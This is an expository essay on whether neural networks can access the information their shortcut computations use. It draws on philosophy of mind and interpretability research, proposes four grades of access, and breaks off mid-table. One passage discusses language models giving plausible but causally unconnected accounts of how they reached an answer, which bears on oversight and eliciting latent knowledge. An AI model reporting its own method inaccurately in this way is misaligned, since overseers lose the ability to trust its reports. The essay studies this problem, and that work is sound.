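# Whether neural networks have access to the information their shortcut computations use

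## Shortcut computations and the question of access

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through an automatic procedure that gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies how the finished network gets from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that tries to work this out from the network's internals. It points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

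A network can therefore reach correct answers while skipping steps the task seems to require. When it does, it is unclear what information the network has. It may contain the facts its answers depend on, in a form that the network or an observer could use for something else. Or it may only run a procedure, with those facts appearing only in an observer's description of that procedure.

### The parts of a transformer

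Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that lets non-specialists look inside such models, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one version of the Llama model. The network turns the token at each position in the sequence into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these lists one layer at a time. The list at a given position after a given layer is called an activation.

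After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input, but the network computes new activations each time. Very roughly, the weights determine how the network operates, and the activations hold what it is currently operating on.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes two short lists of numbers for each position, a query and a key. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more information flows from the second to the first. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation after a layer as the activation before it plus the contributions of attention and the MLP, so neither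 part overwrites the existing activation. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, a final step converts the activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token. To produce another token, it runs the whole computation again on the lengthened text. The number of layers does not grow with the input, so a single run can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence. Within one run, a task that seems to need a hundred successive steps has to fit into those layers.

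### Right answers by another route

A shortcut computation is a learned computation that gives the right answer on the training distribution (the kind of inputs used in training) without carrying out the steps that define the task. For example, a hypothetical network that sorts whole numbers into odd and even might use only the last digit, outputting "even" for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and "odd" for the rest. Following the definition of an even number would instead mean dividing by two and checking for a remainder.

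The last-digit rule holds for every whole number in decimal notation, including numbers far longer than any in the network's training data, because ten is divisible by two and so every digit except the last contributes an even amount. The rule would fail in base nine, where ten is written as 11. Other shortcuts are right only on the training distribution. If training had used no number above 999, the network might have stored a table of a thousand answers, which would not include one for 7,394.

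Machine-learning researchers often use "shortcut" in a different sense. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses it for reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training. Suppose all the even numbers in the training examples happened to be printed in blue. A network that relied on colour would pass any test from the same batch but fail on numbers printed in black. The blue ink is usually called a spurious cue. The last digit is not a spurious cue, because it helps just as much after training.

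Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, distinguish the two senses, and they found the computational kind in real networks. They studied finite automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and update an internal state after each, based only on the old state and the latest symbol. One of the simplest reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Running this machine step by step on a string of 100 symbols takes 100 updates in a row. Liu and colleagues count a network as a shortcut if it gives exactly the same states while its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. They proved that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length can do this for any finite automaton. It can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and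 so on, instead of processing the symbols one by one. For the odd-or-even machine, one layer is enough, because attention can total the 1s in one operation and the MLP can then work out whether the total is odd.

To test whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of between 1 and 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. On every automaton, the best runs got more than 99% of the states right on new strings of the same kind. Memorisation could not explain this, because training covered at most a million of a vastly larger number of possible strings. But on the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell on longer strings and when the proportion of 1s differed from the half used in training, while recurrent networks, which process a string symbol by symbol, remained perfectly accurate.

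The transformer probably counts the 1s and then converts the count to odd or even, but has learned the conversion only for counts that were common in training. The evidence is mainly the pattern of errors, as Liu and colleagues did not attempt a full analysis of the trained networks' internals. If they are right, the shortcut is exact when fully learned, but a partly learned version is reliable only on familiar inputs. The shortcut also depends on the count, which the step-by-step method never needs, so someone who looked only at the definition of the task would not think to search for it.

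Training a network on the steps of a method as well as the answers can fail to prevent shortcuts. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) examined a standard network trained on both the intermediate states and the final output of insertion sort, which takes the items of a list in turn and moves each one left into its place. Error on the final answer dropped quickly, while error on the intermediate states barely moved. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then fed the activations from each step early into the network's output stage. Half of the 64 test lists came out fully sorted by step 4, and 52 did by step 10, whereas insertion sort itself finished none of them before step 14. The network was evidently not following insertion sort, but the experiment does not show what it was doing instead.

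A method that nobody planned can also be sophisticated. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock, with a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

### Doing a thing and being able to state it

People also do things by methods they cannot describe. Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a person can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to tell how they keep their balance, and may even have an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle had already distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a rule first, because one can consult a rule well or badly, so doing that intelligently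 would require another rule, and so on without end.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney warns that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense, and that in ordinary English they often amount to the same thing. For example, a dog with some training knows how to sit when told and knows that it should. Cognitive scientists later recast Ryle's contrast as one between procedural and declarative knowledge. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player, who can use declarative knowledge to learn the proper technique for a serve but needs procedural knowledge to perform it with the right timing.

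For judging networks, procedural knowledge can be defined simply as the ability to do something, whether or not any part of the system represents the rule its behaviour follows. Declarative knowledge is holding a fact or rule in a form that can serve as a premise in further reasoning.

People can use information to perform a task without having access to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a patient, HM, who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, yet improved over ten trials at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. However, HM needed to hear the instructions again before each trial, and some philosophers take this to show that declarative knowledge also played a part in his performance. The same entry discusses ball players who make a catch by shifting their gaze ahead of the ball but falsely believe that they watch it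 all the way.

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the terms "declarative" and "procedural", sometimes with a shift of meaning. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) calls a task declarative when its transformers memorise random sequences of 64 tokens, and procedural when they trace a path through unseen graphs. This sorts tasks by whether they are solved with stored content or a general skill. It does not settle whether a network that has the skill could also reason from the rule behind it.

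The odd-and-even network has the procedural knowledge, since it sorts the numbers. Whether it has any further knowledge can be asked separately about the content its computation operates on (the last digit) and the procedure it applies to that content (the rule that takes 4 to "even" and 7 to "odd"). The digit must affect the activations, because otherwise the output could not vary with it. The rule need not appear in the activations, because it may be only what the weights do to a digit. The network may also contain nothing that corresponds to the reason the rule works, which is that ten is divisible by two.

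### Instruments for looking inside

Researchers who want to settle such questions by looking inside a network mostly rely on a few tools. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. To probe the odd-and-even network for the last digit, they would run it on a few thousand numbers, save the activations from one layer, label each set with the correct digit, and train the probe to predict the labels, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. Probes are usually simple, and many only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

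A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with some property of the input, such as ending in a 4, and strengthening or weakening the pattern changes the network's behaviour correspondingly. Early work looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now more often look for a particular combination of many neurons, pictured as a direction in the space of possible activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the literature also uses "feature" for the property itself. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal pattern, from the content, which is the property it stands for.

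Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on another to see how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activation at one layer and position. They then run the second prompt, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. A full experiment repeats this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

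### Why it matters, and how to judge a claim

Observing a network's behaviour often does not reveal what that behaviour depends on. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give the same output for every input while one relies on something robust and the other on something brittle. The remaining options are to ask the network, if it is a language model, or to read its activations. Either can work only if the network holds the information in a form that its answers can draw on or that someone reading its activations can extract. If a network merely runs a procedure, it may answer a question about its method with a plausible account drawn from elsewhere, much as a language model can add 36 and 59 in one way and describe another. The difficulty is greatest where people most want an answer, in the problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a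 network to state facts it relies on when nobody can check the statement independently.

A claim that a network "has access" to information therefore has to be tested in steps, and their order matters. The first step is to define "access", because the same experiment can support a weak claim without bearing on a stronger one. The second is to work out roughly what the network is computing, which determines whether to look for a last digit, a count or a remainder. Researchers can then test whether that information is present in the activations and whether the output depends on it. Information that passes both tests may still be usable only by the computation that produced it, so separate tests are needed to find out whether other computations can use it and whether the network can report it. In some cases no reading will be possible, and evaluators need to be able to recognise those cases.

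## Deciding what "access" is to mean

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped to predict the rival's play, since an opponent could usually chase its queen around the board. Dennett pointed out that although the program explicitly represented many other things, nothing in it had the content "I should get my queen out early".

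The philosopher Robert Cummins asked in *Inexplicit Information* (1986) what the designer's description of the chess program means. It might mean only that the program plays as if it had the goal of moving its queen early. Cummins pursued a stronger reading, in which the system actually contains information about early queen moves that helps explain its play, even though nothing in the system represents that information. He called this inexplicit information and allowed that it can be false.

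Cummins set one version of the story aside as boring. In that version, the chess program has a rule that makes it adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so running the rule produces an explicit goal, "deploy the queen", which appears nowhere in the code. Cummins was concerned with what a system represents while it runs, so applying his view to a neural network means looking at its activations.

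### Information that nothing represents

A system that finds faults in electrical circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. If it is checking the capacitors, the power supply must be working. The system need not record this anywhere, because the step it has reached in the program implies it. Cummins calls such information control-implicit and notes that programmers rely on it all the time.

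Cummins imagines a badly built chess program that moves its queen much too early. The program checks its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and gets to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move for the others. Its designer tuned the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game, when aggression is useful. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the other pieces' moves score poorly and the program moves the queen instead.

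A transformer runs the same layers in the same order on every input, so the parallel is loose. Still, suppose some of its neurons become active only when earlier layers have detected French text. A probe trained on those neurons could predict the language of the text very well. But the neurons might be computing the gender of a noun, and it might be that no other part of the model uses their activity as a sign of French. An observer can infer the language from them, just as an observer of the fault-finder can infer the state of the power supply.

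Domain-implicit information lies partly in the surroundings. Cummins's example is a set of directions to his house that uses only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. Anyone who follows the directions will get there, but they don't state where he lives, and it can't be deduced from them alone. Someone who also had directions to his friend Paul's house could find out whether the two men lived in the same place only by following both routes, on the ground or on a detailed map. Still, a visitor who followed the directions and ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain that they gave the wrong information.

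A chess program could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor, and good opponents might exploit them in much the same way each time, until only the queen could protect its knights. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal.

The odd-and-even network also has domain-implicit information, since it depends on a fact about base ten that its weights need not represent. It would fail on numbers written in base nine, just as directions that mention a parked car fail once the car has moved.

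### Following a rule and knowing it

The remaining kind of inexplicit information matters most for neural networks. Cummins introduces it with a system that diagnoses faulty appliances. An expert's system might contain this rule:

(R) If the appliance does not start, find out whether it is plugged in.

Most people begin instead with a belief:

(B) If the appliance is not plugged in, it will not start.

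Cummins argues that (R) and (B) differ in what the system knows, not just in the format of that knowledge. A system with (R) knows what to do, while a system with (B) has to work it out. The second system therefore needs some ability to reason from a goal to the means of reaching it, and it will be slower and make different mistakes. The belief can also be used for other goals. Someone who wants to make sure that a machine stays off can infer from (B) that unplugging it will work, but can't infer this from (R).

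A system can also have (R) itself either as an item in memory it consults or as an instruction in the program it executes. Suppose the chess program contains the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. The programmer presumably believed this was good advice, but the program, Cummins says, simply executes it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it without representing any rule about stretching. The program does represent the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game has just begun, because it records them and its later steps rely on those records. It therefore has access to the content it operates on but not to the procedure it applies.

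Cummins argues that the instruction stored on disk is a representation to the interpreter, the separate software that reads the program and carries it out. The chess program never reads its own file. If an engineer built the same program into a circuit, nothing would represent the instruction. A neural network's weights are in much the same position. The software that runs the network reads them from a file, but the network's own computations operate on activations and cannot read that file.

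Cummins ends with minimum conditions for a state to count as knowledge or belief. The system must represent the information, and the representation must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment in light of evidence. By this standard, a system can play chess or diagnose appliances without knowing what chess players or repairers typically know. Cummins still regards executed rules as the more basic part of any explanation, since stored knowledge would never lead to behaviour without instructions for using it.

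### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

Cummins's conditions do not distinguish a network that sorts numbers by their last digit from one that stores a table of a thousand answers. Both give the same outputs on numbers up to 999, and neither represents the last-digit rule. Yet the first seems to have captured something that the second has not.

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a condition that separates such cases, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system knows a rule explicitly if it contains a statement of the rule and retrieves it when needed. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches what the rule describes. A system can easily conform to more than one rule in this sense. Budding imagines a network that tells cats from dogs, whose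 behaviour may fit equally well the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. W. V. Quine had raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked what makes one set of rules the right one if many sets fit what people say and nobody can state the rules they follow.

Davies answered this by looking at what causes the behaviour. When several inputs and outputs share a pattern, the test is whether the system contains a mechanism that "operates as a causal common factor" in producing all of them. Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If one internal process handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however it is worded, the network meets the condition for that fact, but it fails if it has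 memorised each sentence separately, even though its answers are the same. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by interfering with the network, because altering a common cause changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, whereas altering one memorised item changes only one answer.

Davies added two conditions. The inputs and outputs must have a meaning, which is easy to grant for a language model. Inputs of the same kind must also share some property that makes the network process them in the same way. Davies thought that neural networks would generally fail this second condition, because they represent each item across many units, in a pattern that changes with context. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so there is no single pattern to trigger a single mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical.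 Language models give similar activations to words and phrases with similar meanings, and that similarity may be enough for the model to process them in the same way.

As evidence that this happens, Budding cites experiments from 2022 by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early language model, GPT-J. Meng's group disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and then restored the original activations bit by bit to see which of them brought the answer back. The MLPs in the middle layers mattered most. The researchers then changed the weights of one such MLP to link the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The model's answers to paraphrases of the prompt mostly changed too, while its answers to unrelated prompts mostly stayed the same.

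That is roughly what we would expect from a common cause, but Budding calls the evidence preliminary, with good reason. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the first experiment had located the fact. Budding takes this to mean that the method may not locate common causes reliably and that a fact may be spread over several layers. But if an edit works almost anywhere, it may also be installing a new common cause that overrides whatever produced the old answer. In that case the experiments show that a language model can contain a common cause for a fact, but are weaker evidence about whether it had one before the edit.

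### One network, two verdicts

An investigator would look for different things under the two approaches. Suppose the odd-and-even network contains one internal signal that switches on for every number ending in an even digit and determines the output. An investigator who follows Davies would disrupt the components that produce this signal and check whether the answers for 14, 208 and 7,396 all change while the answers for odd numbers stay the same. If so, the network has tacit knowledge that numbers ending in an even digit are even.

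An investigator who follows Cummins could accept that result and still deny that the network knows the rule. They would look for a state that represents the rule itself, and for some other computation that draws conclusions from it, such as that a number ending in 4 cannot be the product of two odd numbers. They would also want that state to change when evidence counts against the rule. Further training on numbers in base nine would change the network's behaviour, but the training procedure would make that change from outside, much as a programmer rewrites an instruction. On Cummins's reasoning, the network would still only execute the rule.

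Some of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Budding acknowledges that the term is controversial, partly because tacit states tend to serve one task, while beliefs can serve many. The rest affects what we can expect of the network. If a rule has a single common cause, the network should treat new cases of the same kind consistently, and one repair should fix them all. Expecting the network to use the rule for anything else requires further evidence that the rule can serve as a premise.

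Whether a network meets Davies's condition also depends on which pattern is in question. The odd-and-even network might have ten separate mechanisms, one for each final digit, and no shared signal for even digits. It would then have tacit knowledge of ten small rules, such as that numbers ending in 4 are even, but not of the general rule that covers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 together. A claim of tacit knowledge therefore has to state the rule exactly, and the experiment has to interfere with the network at the level of that rule.

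The same experiments can produce the kind of evidence Cummins asks for. Budding mentions a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then generated the statement that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This goes beyond giving the new answer to a reworded question. The model seems to have used the tower's new location as a premise, combining it with other information about Berlin, though a single example gives little idea of how far that ability extends.

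### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to it

The question of whether information can serve purposes other than its original one also arises in child development. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that human development depends on "representational redescription", a process through which information in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system. She and the philosopher Andy Clark had applied the idea to neural networks in a 1993 essay, *The Cognizer's Innards*.

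Karmiloff-Smith's theory came from watching children perform tasks such as drawing. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets*, a commentary on the essay, explains it through an imaginary child named Paloma, who behaves as the children in those studies did. Paloma first learns to draw a person slowly, then fluently, but she can only run through the whole routine and cannot get at its parts. Later, when asked to draw a man that does not exist, she can leave out a leg. Later still, she can swap an arm and a leg. In Karmiloff-Smith's data from several areas of skill, children had a fluent but inflexible routine at three to four years of age, first changed its parts at about five, and could talk about them at about six or seven.

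According to Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, the child has recoded the routine in a new format that makes its parts explicit, while keeping the original. They argued that ordinary neural networks model only the early stage well. A trained network mixes together everything it has learned about a task, which makes it efficient but leaves no way to use one part of that knowledge without the rest. They suggested that a more capable system might copy a trained network and strip the copy down to its most important units, which other processes could then manipulate.

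Abrahamsen doubted both the explanation and the remedy. She suggested that the child may have gained new processes that operate on old representations. Paloma had a concept of a leg before she learned to draw people, and she may have become able to use it to find the leg within her drawing routine. This account needs fewer representations, but general-purpose processes should improve many skills at once, and Karmiloff-Smith held that each skill develops on its own schedule. Abrahamsen thought the ages in Karmiloff-Smith's data were similar enough across skills to put that in doubt. She also pointed out that a simple network can produce the results of a procedure with many steps while nothing in its activity corresponds to the steps, so stripping down a copy by removing units would not recover the steps. The transformers that learn shortcuts to automata may be like this, since they reach the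 right state without passing through the earlier ones in order.

Abrahamsen's alternative changes how to interpret a second computation's failure to use some piece of information. The information may be in an unsuitable form, or the second computation may never have learned to use it. In the latter case, further training could make the information available without changing the part of the network that produces it.

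Dennett also replied to the essay, in *Learning and Labeling* (1993). Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had suggested that people can use language because they can redescribe what they know, and that some other mammals may share the underlying ability. Dennett defended roughly the reverse. A child who hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may start repeating the words near the stove with little idea of what they mean. This gives the child a label that is easy to recognise and can come to mind away from the stove, and such labels can eventually become things to think about. Dennett compares them to check marks that someone puts on shoe boxes while searching them for a key. A mark is useful because it is distinctive and separate from the contents of the box. On Dennett's view, a polar bear deals expertly with snow but cannot consider its concept of snow, because it has no language with which to separate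 the concept from the skills that contain it.

Dennett offered this as speculation, and he warned against exaggerating how far what a creature learns is confined to a particular skill. A trained pianist will probably find the pedals of an organ easier than a beginner does, and rats that have learned a maze have learned how to get to the food, which is more general than a sequence of leg movements. So creatures can put some of what they learn to new uses without words. Still, his account suggests why writing something down makes a difference. A language model reads its own output as input, so once it has written "the last digit is 4", it can use that result separately from the computation that produced it.

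### Explicitness as the cost of getting at information

Almost any information is available to a process that can do enough work. A network's input and weights together determine everything the network will compute, so in one sense the input already contains every result. Computation changes how much work remains. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that information is more explicit the less work a system must do to get it. For example, a system can read the last digit of "7,396" directly, but if the number is written as "86 × 86", the system has to do some multiplication to find that digit, unless it has memorised the squares. Machine-learning researchers now have a related formal measure, called usable information, of what a reader with limited computing power can extract.

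Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) contrasts Kirsh's proposal with the older view of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that information is explicit when the system contains a distinct symbol for it. Kirsh had noted that a printed word has a definite place, keeps its meaning when moved, has a definite meaning, and makes that meaning directly accessible to anyone who knows the language. When a network spreads each item of information over many units and uses each unit for many items, it is doubtful that the items have the first three properties. Clark and others concluded that explicitness should depend on the last property, direct accessibility. Clark measured it by how easily a system can use the information and in how many ways. Kirsh, as Steiner reads him, also required a distinct physical state.

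It is hard to say how little processing a system must need to read an item for that item to count as explicit. Kirsh favoured a strict standard on which the system has to read the item in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the item's size. By that standard, hardly any sentence would state its meaning explicitly, because long sentences take longer to understand than short ones. *Explicitness with psychological ground* avoids choosing a cut-off by treating explicitness as a matter of degree, but it also keeps a requirement about structure.

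Steiner thinks accounts based on accessibility confuse a property of the representation with an ability of the system that uses it. For example, parts of the visual system seem to carry information that shapes what a person sees but that the rest of the mind cannot draw on. An account that requires information to be available for many uses implies that this information is not explicitly represented, although it is physically there and has effects. Such an account also blurs the difference between information that a system could access and information that it is accessing now. A language model's weights may enable it to name the capital of France at any time, but its activations need not carry any information about Paris while it processes a soup recipe.

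Steiner therefore defines explicit representation by physical presence again, but without requiring Fodor's symbols. A system explicitly represents some information at a given time if it contains a distinct structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that information. The structure may share many of its parts with other structures, but it cannot coincide completely with any of them, because nobody could then assign it a single content.

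Suppose the odd-and-even network carries the last digit in a form that only its sorting computation can use. Steiner would say that the network represents the digit explicitly, but on an account like Clark's it does not, so the same experiment could be reported in two conflicting ways. Steiner persuasively separates the presence of information from its accessibility, and his distinction between what a system explicitly represents and what it explicitly knows leaves room for both. Testing for each separately is clearer than arguing over which one to call "explicit".

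### Access for whom?

Asking whether a network has access to information may seem to assume that somebody inside it could have that access. A network is nothing more than its computations, so once we have described them all, there might seem to be nothing left that could have or lack access.

Access does not require an inner reader apart from the network's parts, though the objection is right that a network has none. In Cummins's example, the interpreter and the chess program are both just computations, yet the interpreter has access to the chess program's instructions and the chess program does not. A claim about access relates a piece of information to a process that might use it. The claim can be true or false once we specify the process, and "the network lacks access" is shorthand that omits it.

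In a language model, the process might be a later layer. Suppose the model computes the last digit of a number in layer 20 and adds it to the residual stream. Layer 21 can then use the digit if its weights respond to the direction that carries it, but layer 5 can't, because it has already run at that position. Attention can carry the digit to later positions, but only from layer 21 upwards. If the model outputs the digit as a token, all its layers can use the digit from then on.

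The process might also be the circuit for another task, where a circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. For example, a model needs a number's last digit both to tell whether the number is odd or even and to test whether it is divisible by five. If the divisibility circuit takes the digit from the signal that the odd-and-even circuit uses, rather than computing it separately, then it has access to that signal.

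The process that writes the model's answer may lack access to the last-digit signal, even if the model used that signal to sort a number as odd or even. When a user asks how the model sorted the number, the model runs new computations to produce a reply, and the signal affects the reply only if some path connects the two. Without such a path, the model might still answer that it looked at the last digit, because many texts in its training data explain odd and even numbers that way.

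Finally, a researcher outside the network may have access that no part of the network has. A probe can pick up information that the model does not use. It can also miss information the model relies on, if that information is encoded in a form too complicated for the probe. Outside access may be enough for someone who wants to oversee a network, but it gives them no reason to expect the network to use or mention the information.

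### Four questions to ask

These distinctions lead to four grades of access. The table applies each of them to the odd-and-even example, taking content and procedure separately.

| Grade | What it requires | Content: the number ends in 4 | Procedure: numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A reader of stated power can read the information from the activations | A simple probe recovers the last digit | A simple probe recovers which sorting rule the network is following |
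| Used | Changing the information inside the network changes the output as its content predicts | Replacing the signal for 4 with the signal for 7 turns "even" into "odd" | Replacing the signal for this rule with the signal for another makes the answers fit the other rule |
| Available | Computations other than the one that produced the information can draw on it | A test for divisibility by five uses the same signal | Another computation uses the rule as a premise |
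| Reportable | The network can state the information, and the statement depends causally on the internal state it describes | Changing the signal for the digit changes which digit the network names | Changing the signal for the rule changes which rule the network states |

This scale combines parts of the accounts discussed above, though none of those philosophers and psychologists proposes it. "Present" comes from Steiner's concern with what is physically there, but it requires less, since a probe can succeed on a structure that does not have the function of carrying the information. "Used" adds Davies's requirement of a causal role. "Available" combines Cummins's requirement that information can serve as a premise with Clark's interest in the variety of its uses. "Reportable" corresponds to the last stage of Karmiloff-Smith's theory, but adds a causal requirement to exclude plausible guesses.

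Access to the procedure is harder to test than access to the content. A probe learns to predict something that varies between inputs, as the last digit does. If a network always applies the same rule, the probe has nothing to predict. An experimenter can test for the rule's presence in a network that switches between rules, such as a language model that sorts numbers as odd or even after one instruction and as large or small after another. Even there, the signal that selects a rule may act only as a switch, without representing what the rule is. To show that the rule itself is available, an experimenter would have to find a computation that uses the rule as a premise.

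Changing the weights that carry out a rule will also change the network's answers, but that does not make the rule "used" in the table's sense. The same is true of Cummins's chess program, which would play differently if someone rewrote its instructions. If a single change to the weights alters the answers across the whole pattern that the rule covers, that is evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. It is worth reporting separately as tacit knowledge, because a network can have tacit knowledge of a rule that meets none of the four grades.

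A network can meet one grade without meeting another, even an earlier one. A probe might recover the number of digits in the input although the output never depends on it, so the information is present but unused. The network might rely on the last digit in a form too complicated for a simple probe to recover, in which case the digit is used but not present to that probe. A language model might accurately state a rule from its instructions and then sort the numbers by some other method. Each grade therefore needs its own test, and each result should be stated for a particular reader or process. Passing all four tests would still not be enough to meet Cummins's standard for knowledge, since none of them checks whether the network would revise the information when evidence counted against it.

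## Finding out which computation the network runs

Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row. A network reads a list of four moves and has to give the final order. The moves swap the first and second cups, then the second and third, then the first and second again, and finally the first and third. Someone who carries out the moves one at a time sees the row change from ABC to BAC, then BCA, then CBA, and finally back to ABC.

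The network's correct answer doesn't show that it knows the cups stood in the order CBA before the last move. A person would normally need that order to work out the next one, but the network could have combined the moves in pairs. The first two moves together send the front cup to the back, and the last two together bring the back cup to the front. The second pair undoes the first, so the row ends as it began, and this calculation never uses the order CBA.

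Before testing a network for a particular piece of information, an analyst needs at least a rough idea of which computation the network runs. Otherwise, they may credit the network with information that its computation never uses.

### Composing moves instead of tracking states

The pairing trick works for every finite automaton. Liu and colleagues use it to prove that a transformer can replace T sequential steps with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. Each input symbol determines a function from the machine's current state to its next state. In the odd-or-even machine, 1 flips the state and 0 keeps it. Applying two such functions in a row is equivalent to applying a single function of the same kind, and the functions can be grouped in any way without changing the result, as long as they stay in order.

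Each layer can therefore double the number of symbols whose combined effect a position holds. Seven layers are enough for 100 symbols, because seven doublings cover 128. The network applies the combined function to the starting state only at the end.

The shortcut requires a wider network than the step-by-step method because it has to carry a function, which is a list with one entry for each of the automaton's states, instead of a single state. Liu and colleagues showed that the width of the activations needs to grow only in proportion to the number of states, and the width of the MLPs only with its square. Without a limit like this, the result would be trivial, because a wide enough network could memorise the answer to every possible string.

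Many automata need even fewer layers. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length if the automaton is "solvable", a technical condition that shuffling three cups meets but shuffling five does not. The proof uses a theorem from the 1960s to break an automaton into simple counters and memory units, much as a number can be factored into primes. A fixed-depth solution of reasonable size for five cups would imply that two classes of circuits, TC0 and NC1, are equal, which theorists doubt.

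These shortcuts also rely on an unexpected quantity other than the count of 1s. One of the automata describes a walker on a row of cells with a wall at each end, who stays put if a move would go through a wall. The step-by-step method needs only the walker's current cell. Liu and colleagues constructed a two-layer solution that instead finds the last time the walker was at a wall. In trained networks, they found attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) that pick out those moments.

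A network might track states one by one, compose moves in pairs, or use a shallower algebraic method, and each produces different intermediate information. Theory does not yet predict which method training will find. One open question listed in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) is when training favours the algebraic shortcuts over the other two methods.

### Four ways to track shuffled objects

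Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested such candidates in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained transformers to read 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and output the order after each one. They chose this task partly because many other tracking problems can be translated into shuffling five objects. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model that already had some training on ordinary text.

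They considered four algorithms. In the sequential algorithm, each position takes the order from the position before it and applies its own move, so the computation needs one layer per move. The parallel algorithm computes every order within a fixed number of layers. The associative algorithm composes neighbouring moves in the way just described.

The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the overall rearrangement. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Three of the six orders of three cups have even parity and three have odd, so knowing the parity halves the options. A network can find the parity in a few layers by counting the odd moves, just as it can count the 1s in a string. It then works out the rest of the answer by composing moves associatively.

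A network running the associative algorithm combines the four cup moves, a0, a1, a2 and a3, in pairs. After the first layer, the second position holds the combined move a0a1 and the fourth holds a2a3. In the second layer, the fourth position fetches a0a1 from the second position and computes (a0a1)(a2a3), which is the final answer.

The network has to output the order after every move, so the third position computes a0a1a2, which gives the order CBA. It finishes in the same layer as the fourth position, too late for the fourth position to use the result. The network therefore uses CBA for its third answer but not for its fourth. A probe on the third position would still find CBA, and an analyst could easily mistake this for proof that the network tracks the cups one move at a time.

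Li and colleagues worked out what each algorithm should look like under two tests. In the first, they used a probe to try to read the current order from the activations at each layer. The second was a form of activation patching. They took two sequences that differed only in the first move and ran the network on the altered one. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations at every position from the start up to some cut-off with those from the original sequence. If this brings back the original answer, later layers still use information from those positions. As information moves towards the end of the sequence, more positions have to be restored to have any effect.

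| Algorithm | What a probe should read after layer *l*, with T moves | How long the restored stretch must be |
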